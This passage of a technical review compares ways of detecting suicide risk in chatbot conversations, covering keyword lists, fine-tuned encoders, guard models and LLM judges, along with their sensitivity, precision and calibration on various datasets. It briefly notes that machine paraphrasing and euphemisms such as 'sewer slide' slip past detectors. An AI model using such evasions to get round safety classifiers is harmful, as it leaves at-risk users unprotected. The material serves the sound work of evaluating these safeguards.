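| I've been having thoughts of suicide. | Yes | 3 | Hit |
| i feel hopeless and dont want to be here anymore | Yes | 4 | Hit |
| They'd all be fine without me. | Yes | 1 | Miss |
| im feeling suicdal again | Yes | 1 | Miss |
| I'm not suicidal, I just need sources for an essay on suicide prevention. | No | 1 | Correctly ignored |
| My friend says she's suicidal and I don't know how to help. | No | 3 | False alarm |
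| I don't want to be here, this meeting is endless. | No | 3 | False alarm |
| I was suicidal two years ago and I'm so glad I got help. | No | 3 | False alarm |

Sensitivity is 50% and precision 40%, though I chose awkward messages would be the fair objection to reading anything into those rates.

Some fixes for these errors would cause new ones. Adding the misspelling "suicdal" to the list would catch one of the missed messages without adding false alarms. Adding "fine without me" would catch the other, but the rules would then also flag "The meeting went fine without me." Ignoring "was suicidal" would stop the rules from flagging the recovery message, but they would also miss "I was suicidal an hour ago."

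### Results on phones, in telehealth chat and in clinical notes

In the most useful recent test, by Bloom and colleagues, trained raters labelled 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones and found 749 (0.44%) related to suicide. The lexicon had a sensitivity of 86% and a precision of 57%, or about 640 correct flags and 490 false ones. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was given eight labelled examples, had the same sensitivity but a precision of 36%, so it raised more than twice as many false flags. Two older lexicons, one of them from Swaminathan and colleagues, did worse than both.

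This is weaker evidence for word lists than it looks. The raters labelled any reference to suicide, including jokes, which is close to what a word list detects. The team had tuned the lexicon on entries from one of the same groups of teenagers, but didn't fine-tune the model. Language models had also corrected the spelling and translated longer foreign-language messages before the team applied the lexicon.

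The precision also overstates how often a flag identifies someone who is actively suicidal. The lexicon flagged 8,247 of the 2.14 million entries in one group's full set. Staff read all the flagged entries and judged 53% to be related to suicide. An estimated 14.5% of those expressed the writer's own active, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour in earnest, which is about one in thirteen of all flagged entries. This count leaves out passive ideation. GPT-4o mini found 65% of the earnest, current, first-person entries, with a precision of 34%.

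The lexicon performed even worse when fewer entries were related to suicide. Among 30 younger participants, only 34 of 54,221 entries were, and the lexicon's F1 score dropped from 0.68 to 0.40. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score that is low if either is low.

Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much the performance of rules depends on the type of text. The systematic review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* lists a 2018 rule-based system that found suicidal ideation in London psychiatric notes with a sensitivity of 87.8% and a precision of 91.7%. Clinicians describe ideation in fairly standard terms, which suits rules. Crude matching can still fail on notes. In *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, it averaged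 an F1 of 0.22 for depression symptoms in 85 notes, compared with 0.55 for a group of older language models.

In October 2022, Swaminathan and colleagues used a list of 275 terms to screen 102,471 patient chat messages for crises, which included domestic violence and thoughts of harming others. The terms were broad ("feel terrible" was one), and only 5.7% of the 9,795 flagged messages were crises. They then applied a logistic regression, a simple trained classifier that weighs words and short phrases, to the flagged messages. It kept 97% of the crises and raised precision to 66%, cutting false alarms from roughly 9,200 to under 300.

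The list's own sensitivity is less certain. The paper reports 99.3% and describes four missed crises, but its breakdown of the messages shows 28 crises among those the list filtered out, which would make the sensitivity 95.0%. Both figures could be too high, because the team assumed that an unflagged message was harmless unless staff had reported it.

The list also limited what the classifier could learn, because every training message had to contain a listed term. To avoid this bias, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (*Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, 2026) used a small language model instead of keywords to choose which clinical notes to label.

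### Signal words in Chinese group chats

A listed word can also mark where to start reading. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups related to suicide. A language model proposed signal words from the chats, and two psychology experts removed the false ones. The final lexicon had 2,142 explicit entries and 1,366 implicit ones, such as abbreviations, euphemisms and words that sound like other words.

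Each message with a signal word became the centre of a segment. An algorithm added the messages before and after it, as long as the gaps were under five minutes, up to 30 messages and one hour. It also followed reply links to older messages. The resulting 13,312 segments averaged 19 messages and between four and five participants.

The surrounding chat could reverse a message's apparent meaning. One user wrote openly about dying, but a friend's next message showed that the user had just lost a game, and experts rated the risk as low. Another user wrote about wanting to "leave", which looks harmless on its own, but experts rated that user as high risk because the rest of the conversation showed a lasting sense that life was meaningless.

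About 35% of the selected segments were irrelevant, even though they came from groups devoted to the subject. In an analysis using 442 of the signal words (390 implicit and 52 explicit), 37.6% of high-risk segments contained only implicit words. That share might be smaller with the full lexicon, because the subset had so few explicit words. It is unknown how much risk the lexicon missed, because the dataset excluded conversations without a signal word.

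Wang and colleagues then asked more than 40 language models to assign each segment to one of six levels, giving each model three labelled examples per level. The scores below are F1 averaged over the levels, in percent.

| Model | Full segment | Signal words masked | Flagged message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 71.1 |
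| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 67.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that context is essential, but most of these drops are only a few points, and Qwen3-32B did better without it. Masking the signal words also made little difference, so much of the information the models used was evidently elsewhere in the chat. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect, raising the score of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 23.3 to 82.7. These scores call for some caution because 17 language models voted on many of the labels. The team dropped the 36.1% of cases labelled this way on which fewer than two-thirds of the models agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones.

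### Phrasings that rules miss

Indirect statements are the hardest to list in advance. The missed messages that Swaminathan and colleagues examined included "tired of being alive", "not exist" and "not feeling okay". An operator can add all three phrases to the rules, but the last would also flag messages from people who only have a cold. Some of the teenagers in the study by Bloom and colleagues referred to earlier attempts without using any suicide-related word, so only someone who knew their history could have understood them.

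Slang and euphemism change quickly, partly because people invent new terms to get past filters. "Sewer slide" is a sound-alike for "suicide", and Chinese users do the same with homophones and romanised abbreviations. Keyword lists therefore need regular updates, and trained classifiers can also miss a user's private symbols.

Rules can allow for misspellings more safely in long words than in short ones. A rule can accept any word within one letter of "suicidal", but the same tolerance for "die" also matches "diet", "dip" and "tie". Correcting the spelling with a language model first works better, but it loses much of the speed and simplicity that made rules attractive.

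Keyword lists can fail completely on other languages. An English list will usually match nothing in a Portuguese message, and it may miss a disclosure if the user has switched languages during the conversation.

Risk can also build up over several messages, none of which would justify a flag alone. Rules can add up points across messages, but a long conversation about a bad week at work would also accumulate points. In SuiChat-CN, models recognised suicide attempts poorly from the first 30% of a conversation and much better once they had seen most of it, so even a good detector may need to wait for more messages.

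### Harmless messages that rules flag

Idiom and exaggeration were the most common content in the teenagers' suicide-related entries, at 20.2%. A typical example is "Missed the bus kms". Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made such jokes about as often as those without one, so flagging them did little to identify who was at risk.

Song lyrics, films and games cause similar problems. An exclusion list can filter out well-known titles, but not a verse the user wrote, which might be art or disclosure. News is more regular in form. *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* (2017) used separate classes for news reports, memorials, campaigns and suicidal ideation. Word lists and regular expressions were useful inputs to its trained classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.69 for ideation.

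Recovery stories contain the same words as disclosures and differ mainly in tense. About 10% of the suicide-related entries on the teenagers' phones were about the past. A rule can filter out messages that contain "years ago", but it could then miss people who mention an old attempt because their suicidal thoughts have come back.

Concern for a friend counts as a false alarm only under some definitions, and it is linked to the writer's own history. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour sent supportive messages to others at risk more often than teenagers without one (odds ratio 3.06, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 8.07).

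### Whether rules are worth keeping

Besides being fast and consistent, rules cost almost nothing to run and can work on the user's own device, so private text doesn't have to leave it. An operator can guarantee that a rule will flag a particular plain statement. When the rules miss a phrase, an engineer can add it the same day and run the new rule over old messages to see what else it catches.

Rules are also easy to audit, but they can still be inaccurate. Lyu and colleagues built a system that applies fixed rules to facts extracted by a language model, and each verdict can be traced to a named rule. When a revision raised the share of replies the system blocked from 6% to 16% on 500 borderline health prompts, the team could attribute a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks to rule changes. Most of the rest came from rewording the instructions for extracting facts. Yet the system's rate of false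 crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for an LLM judge.

The case against rules is that a good classifier already catches the plain statements that rules catch best. If either the rules or the classifier can flag a message, rules help only with messages that contain a listed phrase but score below the classifier's threshold. There may be very few of these, and every broad term adds false alarms. In the phone study, the lexicon wrongly flagged about 0.28% of harmless entries. At that rate, it would add at most about 2,800 false flags per million messages, and fewer if the classifier wrongly flagged some of the same messages.

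Using rules to choose which text a classifier processes can only save computation, and a small classifier needs little. Cerebral's filter made more sense for finding rare crises to label than for reducing the computation for a logistic regression.

None of these studies tested how many more risky messages a system with a strong modern classifier misses when its rules are removed, so they don't show how much the rules add. A short list of rules seems easier to justify than a lexicon of thousands of phrases. It would contain unambiguous first-person statements that the operator wants to flag whatever the classifier's score, and phrases the classifier is known to miss that can be added without flagging many other messages.

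## Tests of trained classifiers on labelled text

A trained classifier learns from examples which wordings tend to accompany risk, so it can flag hints that no one wrote a rule for. It also learns whatever else sets the risky examples apart, such as the way people write on one internet forum. A classifier can therefore do very well on text from the same source as its training data, which is what most published scores measure, and badly on messages to a chatbot.

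### Three designs

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the simplest design, the language model is left unchanged and only a small classifier is trained, using the embeddings of the labelled examples. Training is quick and needs little hardware, but the classifier can use only the distinctions that the embedding preserves. If "I was suicidal two years ago" and "I'm suicidal again" get nearly the same numbers, the classifier will have difficulty separating them.

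In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) used BERT, a 2018 language model, to turn each post into embeddings. A small network then detected patterns in short runs of words and combined the strongest match for each pattern into a score between 0 and 1. According to *Beyond Simulations*, Ash also uses an embedding-based classifier to select messages for a slower LLM to verify.

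BERT is an encoder, a model that converts text into a numerical representation but doesn't write replies. Fine-tuning adds an output layer and adjusts the encoder's own weights on the labelled examples, so the representation can change to separate a past crisis from a present one. Encoders are small by current standards, and some run on an ordinary computer processor. Their main weakness for chatbot conversations is that many can process only a few hundred words at a time.

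The third design is a guard model. MindGuard's prompt contains a safety policy, the conversation so far, and an instruction to output "Safety: Safe" or "Safety: Unsafe". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" after "Safety:". Farinhas and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard model. Such models may have been trained on very little data about self-harm. Zhang and Ren point out that the original Llama Guard was trained on about 10,200 labelled prompts, of which 89 concerned self-harm.

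### Where the labels come from

Labelling posts by the forum they came from takes the least effort. In Zhang and Ren's training data, every post from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, is labelled as self-harm and every post from r/teenagers as harmless. Models trained on Reddit data can achieve high scores. The model card for *roberta base suicide prediction phr v2*, a fine-tuned encoder, reports 99.0% precision and 98.5% sensitivity on Reddit posts labelled suicide or non-suicide.

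Forum names are poor evidence of risk in individual posts. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist read 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch and found no clear personal risk in 127 of them, some of which offered support or asked about a friend. The team deliberately collected more posts from the ends of the severity scale, so the forum's true share may be lower. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) examined the posting histories of 150 users and found that 84% of first posts on r/SuicideWatch explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis. A classifier trained with forum names as labels learns to call the other 16% risky too.

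Human labels are better, but the labelling instructions can make the task too easy. Two people labelled the 37,821 posts in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026). Their rubric describes the non-suicidal class as public matters or casual conversation, such as politics, sports and vacations. It doesn't cover posts from people who are miserable but not suicidal, which a chatbot's detector will often have to judge.

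Researchers also make tests easier when they discard texts that labellers disagree on, because a chatbot operator can't discard such messages. In *Comparative analysis of BERT-based and generative large language models*, Oliveira, Bessa and Teles (2024) asked three psychologists to label tweets in Brazilian Portuguese and dropped the 1,513 on which the psychologists disagreed, more than a quarter of the distinct tweets.

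Language models now supply many training labels. To label the training posts for CRADLE Bench, Byun and colleagues took the majority answer of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three agreed on 71% of the 4,287 posts and two agreed on another 26%; the team discarded the rest. The same vote exactly matched the clinicians' labels on 84.5% of the test posts, so perhaps one training label in seven differs from what a clinician would have chosen. That comparison slightly favours the models, because an expert rechecked only the 131 test posts where the clinicians' labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude, which left any mistake the clinicians and models shared uncorrected.

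### Class balance and the meaning of a score

If only one training example in 2,000 were risky, a classifier could do well in training by calling everything harmless. Researchers therefore raise the share of risky examples. Oliveira and colleagues generated 1,151 synthetic risky sentences and removed some harmless ones, which made the classes roughly equal in size. Balancing is sensible for training, but a balanced test set overstates the precision a classifier would have in use. *Text Psychometrics*, a study of Crisis Text Line conversations, reasonably argues that balancing a test set makes scores comparable across methods and subjects with different base rates. It also reports a separate evaluation at realistic proportions.

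A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often messages are actually risky, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 80% are risky. Guard models are usually overconfident. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant called the temperature. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 99.99%, the log-odds are about 9. A temperature of 3 lowers the score to 95%, and a temperature of 9 lowers it to 73%.

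*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found that the temperatures that best calibrated general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so their raw scores were badly overconfident. Using a single temperature per model cut the average calibration error to between a third and a sixth of the original. This scaling can't improve detection because it leaves the messages in the same order, so a classifier that ranks a song lyric above a disclosure will still do so. The raw probability was still useful for choosing which labels a person should check, and it worked better than asking the model how confident it was or sampling several answers.

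The temperature also has to suit the text being classified. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the average gap between the original Llama Guard's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 9% to 68% across seven sets of user prompts. An operator who adjusts the scores on one kind of conversation has little reason to trust them on another.

Even a calibrated score measures how likely a message is to belong to a category, not how serious the risk is. Krishnan and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation scores with the psychiatrist's four levels of severity. For identifying posts in the upper two levels, the F1 was 0.86, but 65% of the posts were in those levels, so flagging every post would have produced an F1 of 0.79. Across all four levels, the average F1 was 0.395, and the moderation model assigned the most severe level too often. Using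 such a score to choose between showing a banner and calling an emergency contact would be a mistake.

### From Reddit to chatbot logs

Zhang and Ren, then at IBM and Adobe, provide the clearest published example of a self-harm classifier that worked on its own test set but failed on other data. They trained the classifier on 80% of a set of 40,000 Reddit posts, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%. They then applied it to 20,000 log entries from an internal chatbot platform, which included both users' prompts and the models' replies. Five people had labelled the entries, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed.

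| | Reddit test posts | The same posts, paraphrased by machine | Chatbot logs | Chatbot logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.3% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 69.9% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.77% | 1.87% | 0.37% | 0.09% |

The percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 log entries concerned self-harm. The original detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false flags.

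The drop in precision can be explained simply by how rare self-harm was in the logs. About half of the Reddit test posts came from r/SuicideWatch, while only 0.4% of the log entries concerned self-harm. At its Reddit error rates, the detector would have had a precision of about 20% on the logs. Its actual precision was higher because most log entries look nothing like self-harm, so it wrongly flagged a smaller share of them than on Reddit. Zhang and Ren describe such detectors as almost unusable in practice because of false refusals, which they attribute to the change of text.

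The detector missed nearly two-thirds of the entries it was supposed to find, catching 32 out of 89. This fall in sensitivity is the main failure, because rarity doesn't affect sensitivity. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 27% to 46%.

Results on a second dataset from the same paper support the same conclusion, although it has very few risky cases. It contains 6,000 items that users submitted to an open-source AI project, each with a context, a question and an answer. The original detector caught one of eight self-harm questions and raised 37 false flags. It caught none of the risky contexts, which is odd, because one of the published contexts is a despairing post that the detector should have recognised, since it also appears among the paper's examples of Reddit text.

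#### Why sensitivity fell

Zhang and Ren propose two causes: text written by a language model differs from text written by people, and chatbots cover a far wider range of subjects than the two forums. To test the first, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Sensitivity dropped from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate barely changed. They argue that the paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals, because over 98% of the pairs of original and paraphrased posts scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity.

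The experiment shows that rewording can defeat the detector, but some of the drop in its performance probably comes from paraphrases that removed the signs of risk. One of Zhang and Ren's example paraphrases leaves out the writer's statement about feeling alone. Another changes a post about staying anonymous online to say that the writer has considered "just disappearing", a phrase the original doesn't contain. The detector flagged the altered version, and Zhang and Ren counted that as an error, though a human reader might have flagged it too.

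It also reveals little about users, who write their own messages. A more ordinary explanation for the result on the logs is that the definition of a risky text differed from the one used in training. In training, a risky text was usually a long first-person post by someone in distress. The logs also contain short prompts and chatbot replies, and the paper defines self-harm content as anything that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A chatbot's reply about self-harm may therefore meet that definition without resembling a post by someone in distress.

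#### Retraining on false alarms

To fix the detector, Zhang and Ren ran it over the chatbot logs and had people check everything it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false alarms, selected a varied subset, and added it to the training data as a third class called "neutral", alongside the r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers posts. The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 self-harm entries in the logs and raised 18 false alarms. Another version, which dropped the r/teenagers posts and used the earlier false alarms as its only harmless class, caught 85 and raised 28 false alarms.

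The paper does not say that the researchers kept the 20,000 test entries separate from the logs they searched for false alarms. If the two overlapped, some of the 74 entries that the first detector wrongly flagged may have been in the second detector's training data with the label "neutral". The second detector would then have been tested on some of its own training data, and the 82.2% precision would be too high.

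Overlap is a less convincing explanation for the rise in sensitivity, because the researchers added harmless log entries, not the risky ones the detector had missed. It is surprising that harmless examples alone let it find 51 more risky entries. Perhaps the first detector had learned to separate two styles of Reddit post, and the new class made it use the subject matter. The paper doesn't investigate this. The method is still attractive because an operator already has a supply of false alarms, but anyone who repeats it should set the test logs aside before collecting false alarms for training.

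Results from general safety classifiers suggest that the problem isn't limited to one small model. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several guard models on conversations from seven datasets covering 15 kinds of harm. On new conversations from those datasets, the models' F1 for unsafe content was around 91%. On two datasets excluded from training, it was 66% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 37% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. F1 also depends on the share of cases that are unsafe, so a different share in these two datasets may explain part of the drop, as it did with the logs. Overall accuracy fell less, from 88–89% to 81–85%.

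### MindGuard on conversations with psychologists

Farinhas and colleagues trained on simulated therapy conversations rather than Reddit data. They worked with psychologists to define three categories of user message: safe, self-harm risk and risk of harm to others. They separated the two kinds of risk because clinicians have different duties for each. Suicide risk calls for assessment and safety planning with the patient, while a credible threat to someone else can create a legal duty to protect that person or report the danger.

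MindGuard's "safe" category includes depression without suicidal thoughts and accounts of past trauma. In the training data, it also includes some passive ideation, where the person has strong reasons or support to stay alive. A clinician may well decide that such a message needs no emergency response, but an operator who wants to show a helpline banner for any wish to be dead would count the "safe" label as a miss. MindGuard's published scores wouldn't include these misses.

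For training, the team wrote about 300 scenarios with input from clinical experts. One starts with five messages of lonely small talk, followed by two borderline messages and then the first clear statement of suicidal thoughts. Others stay ambiguous throughout or become calmer. GLM-4.6, an open language model, played every patient and was also the judge that labelled the messages. If it captures only some of the ways suicidal people write, that limitation affected both the examples and the labels.

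The test set is much better because people wrote and labelled the user messages. Ten licensed psychologists each chatted with a therapy model for 25 minutes at a time while playing one of seven kinds of patient. Three other psychologists labelled each user message without seeing the model's answer to it, and the message got the majority label. The finished set has 1,134 user messages in 67 conversations.

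The table shows the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe messages, and then what each model flagged at its default setting.

| Model | False positive rate at 90% sensitivity | Self-harm messages caught (of 20) | Harm-to-others messages caught (of 22) | Safe messages flagged (of 1,092) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 14 | 22 | 40 |
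| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 14 | 12 | 14 |

The first column combines self-harm and threats to others, and there MindGuard 8B is clearly ahead of Llama Guard and of gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of open guard models from OpenAI. For self-harm alone, at the default settings, MindGuard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B both caught 15 of 20 messages, and they wrongly labelled 13 and 12 safe messages as self-harm, respectively. MindGuard's lead comes from threats to others, where it caught all 22. Matching a model 15 times its size on self-harm is still a good result for a detector that has to run on every message.

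By the same counts, 90% sensitivity to all unsafe messages means a lower sensitivity to self-harm. At its default setting, MindGuard 8B flags 37 of the 42 unsafe messages, including every threat to others. To reach 90%, it would have to flag 38, and the extra one would have to be a self-harm message. It would then catch 16 of the 20 self-harm messages, or 80%. The 90% used in the million-message example is therefore too high for a detector meant only to find suicide risk.

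Llama Guard's figure of seven self-harm messages makes it look less capable than it is, because its default threshold is strict. It raised only 11 false flags, and lowering the threshold recovers most of the messages it missed. Lowering the threshold doesn't work for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which has to flag 82% of safe messages to reach 90% sensitivity. The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason before they write a label, so they have probably made their decision by the time they reach the word "unsafe". The probability of that word is then close to 0 or 1 and barely distinguishes a near miss from an unrelated message. For a reasoning model, the probability of one word may be a poor score even when the label is good.

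Training on the subject evidently helped. At the same sensitivity, the untuned Qwen3Guard 8B had a false positive rate of 15.0% on its stricter setting, nearly five times MindGuard's. However, Qwen3Guard used its own general categories, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model which kinds of risk to look for. Farinhas and colleagues also report that chatbots responded more safely in simulated conversations when MindGuard monitored them.

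#### How much 42 messages can establish

The detector caught 38 of 42 unsafe messages, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 78% to 96%. For self-harm alone, it caught 16 of 20, and the interval is 58% to 92%. The self-harm result is therefore compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about one message in 12 to five in 12.

Even these intervals are too narrow. The 42 messages come from only 17 conversations, and someone who hints at suicide once will probably use similar words again. If the classifier caught either all or none of the messages in each conversation, there would in effect be 17 observations, and the interval for 90% sensitivity would widen to about 68% to 97%. The correct width is probably between that and the width of the original interval.

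The false positive rates were measured on 1,092 safe messages, but they also depend on each model's threshold, which is set by the handful of unsafe messages with the lowest scores. With the thresholds held fixed, MindGuard's 3.1% has an interval of about 2.2% to 4.3%, and Llama Guard's 6.6% has one of about 5.3% to 8.2%. These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds. A new set of conversations could shift both thresholds and might even reverse the models' order, although MindGuard was also ahead at 95% sensitivity.

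To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, researchers need around 140 independent risky messages. In conversations like these, where fewer than 2% of user messages show self-harm risk, psychologists would have to label about 7,800 messages to find that many. They would have to label far more in ordinary chatbot traffic, which is why researchers keep using role play and synthetic text.

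### How harmless messages change the result

The choice of harmless messages matters just as much. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, from October 2025, shows this better than any other test, though mostly unintentionally. Verily's filter is an LLM judge, a GPT-type model with a detailed prompt. It first checks whether a message shows a crisis, then identifies the type. The test compares it with two trained classifiers: OpenAI's moderation model, which covers 13 categories, and NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter guard model, which covers 23.

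For the first test, Verily used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half show a crisis, with 100 messages for each of nine types, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis. The other half are about matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. Two clinicians checked the labels and agreed almost perfectly, which isn't surprising, since 91% of the crisis messages state the risk directly. The second test used 794 messages written by people, from the suicide and self-harm category of an NVIDIA safety dataset. The harmless half is much closer in subject to the risky half than in the first test, and two clinicians corrected 6.9% of the original labels.

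| | Verily filter | OpenAI moderation | NVIDIA guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Verily messages | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| Specificity, Verily messages | 99.2% | 99.9% | 75.6% |
| Sensitivity, NVIDIA messages | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity, NVIDIA messages | 85.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |

The filter wrongly flagged 7 of 900 harmless messages in the Verily set and 56 of 397 in the NVIDIA set. The paper projects that if 0.5% of messages showed a crisis, 38% of the filter's flags would be correct at the Verily error rates and 3.4% at the NVIDIA error rates. For OpenAI's model, the figures are 68% and 4.2%. An operator who read only the Verily results might plan for a tenth of the actual number of false alarms, or fewer.

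The first test is also unfair to the competitors. OpenAI's model caught only 41.9% of the crisis messages, partly because it has no category for some of them, such as neglect and psychosis. It caught 67.5% of the suicide messages and 70.2% of the self-harm messages, while Verily's filter caught about 94% of each. That gap is still large, but Verily made the messages and appears to have developed the filter on them. On the human-written messages, the filter's sensitivity was 98.2% and OpenAI's was 88.2%, a statistically significant difference. The three systems' specificities didn't differ significantly.

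The paper's results for individual types of crisis are easy to misread. OpenAI's model has a precision of only 24.3% for self-harm, the figure used earlier to check the precision formula, because the researchers counted any flag on a message about another type of crisis as a false alarm. Of the 286 flags counted as false, 285 were on messages that did show a crisis, such as a threat of suicide or violence. The model flagged only one of the 900 harmless messages. The 24.3% is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure how often the model would flag a harmless message, such as a question about an insurance bill.

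### A classifier for the chatbot's replies

The detectors in these two tests look for risk in what a user writes, while a model from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, checks the chatbot's replies. Mila and ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open-source safety tools, released the model as a beta in July 2026. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small, fine-tuned BERT model that flags replies that encourage suicide or self-harm or give instructions for suicide. It can run on an ordinary processor, and developers can set its threshold.

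Mila's classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out of training. Its sensitivity was about 0.89 on a smaller set of handwritten indirect and coded cases. ROOST acknowledges that the developers still have to make sure the training data works for real chatbot output. Zhang and Ren's experience is a good reason not to expect an F1 of 0.99 on such output, although they moved from human text to chatbot logs, while Mila at least trained on text that imitates a chatbot's.

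The guardrail reads one reply at a time, without the user's message. In the invented conversation about missed shifts, a chatbot that ignores the disclosure and shortens the email hasn't encouraged self-harm, so the classifier would have nothing to flag. Mila (2026) announced a wider purpose for the tool, which includes flagging replies that don't handle a young person's mental health risk with appropriate care. Judging that care requires knowing what the user said, so the guardrail seems unable to do it until the planned versions that read user input and longer conversations are ready. For now, it can stop some harmful replies, but it can't replace a detector that reads the user's messages.

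### Users and risks the tests leave out

#### Other languages

Verily's messages and most of the Reddit datasets are in English. Oliveira and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a model built for the users' language and a multilingual one. They fine-tuned three encoders on their Portuguese tweets and tested them on 100 sentences, half of them suicidal. Two versions of BERTimbau, a BERT model for Brazilian Portuguese, labelled 96 and 94 correctly, and multilingual BERT labelled 87.

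The test used few sentences and excluded the disputed ones, so it is only modest evidence for choosing a single-language encoder. Microsoft's Bing chatbot with GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got the best result in the study, with 98 correct. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap between languages further. That doesn't show how well MindGuard works in Portuguese or on a conversation that switches between two languages, and an average score for all users could hide a serious weakness in one group.

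#### Teenagers

Lawmakers and parents worry most about teenagers, yet few datasets identify them. In Zhang and Ren's original training data, every post from r/teenagers was labelled harmless. A classifier could easily learn to treat talk of school, crushes and video games as a sign of safety, and then give a lower risk score to a 15-year-old who mentions them before disclosing that they are at risk. The version without those posts avoids this problem, but nobody tested either version on teenagers in distress.

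Researchers usually don't know who wrote a Reddit post. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes a suicide risk classifier trained on Reddit posts, states that its developers can't check performance by demographic group for this reason. Lompo (2026), who was building a guardrail for an assistant with English- and French-speaking users, found that the public datasets focused on adults, relied on clinical language or covered too few signs of distress, and created synthetic data instead. This data fills the gap in training, but it is unclear whether the invented teenagers write like real ones.

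Crisis services have more suitable text. About 76% of Crisis Text Line's users are reportedly under 25, and *Text Psychometrics* drew on 52,270 of the service's conversations. But these users had already decided to ask a human counsellor for help, and someone who mentions suicidal thoughts to a chatbot during a history assignment may word them quite differently.

#### Ordinary traffic

Zhang and Ren's logs resemble ordinary use more closely than the other data in these studies. If the retrained detector kept its error rates on general traffic with a prevalence of 0.05%, about a third of its flags would be correct. The corresponding figure for MindGuard was 1.4%. However, MindGuard's harmless test messages came from therapy conversations, so this difference doesn't show that the small BERT-based detector is better.

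The 0.09% false positive rate on an internal company platform suggests that the rate on general traffic could be far lower than therapy tests imply. But possible overlap between the training and test logs may have made that rate look better than it was, and an internal platform probably attracts less fiction and role play than a public chatbot. A company can measure the false positive rate on its own traffic with fairly little work, because almost every flag is an error and people only have to read the flagged messages.

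#### Risk that builds over sessions

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that many evaluations still use a single message with a clear concern. In MindGuard's test, the classifier and the psychologists were both given the earlier part of the conversation, but nothing from previous days. Farinhas and colleagues recognise that a series of changes in mood and behaviour can indicate danger even when no single message calls for action, but they leave detection across sessions to future work.

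A fair test of that ability would need weeks of conversations from the same people, with labels for the whole period as well as for each message. Such a test might also find few early signs. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* examined the earlier Reddit posts of the 150 users who later turned to r/SuicideWatch. Before their first post there, 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal, and the other 13% had expressed only vague or indirect distress. To flag these users sooner, a classifier would have to act on signs that many people show without ever becoming suicidal, which would raise its false positive rate.

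## Comparisons of LLM judges with clinicians

Clinicians can follow the same written criteria as an LLM judge, so researchers can have both label the same conversations and see where their labels differ.

Most researchers who have compared LLM judges with clinicians tested evaluation judges, which grade a chatbot's replies after the conversation ends. The team behind Ash also used an evaluation judge in an audit. A live judge, such as Verily's filter, has to recognise risk in the user without seeing what comes next, so a good score in one role is only weak evidence that a judge would do well in the other.

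### From written criteria to a label

A judge's prompt contains the criteria, the conversation and instructions for formatting the answer. A short invented prompt for a live judge might ask the model to read everything up to the user's latest message and then follow four steps:

1. Copy the user's words that most suggest risk, or write "none".
2. Does the user express a wish to be dead or thoughts of suicide? Answer yes or no.
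3. Are the copied words about the user's own present state? Answer yes or no.
4. Flag the conversation if the answers to 2 and 3 are both yes.

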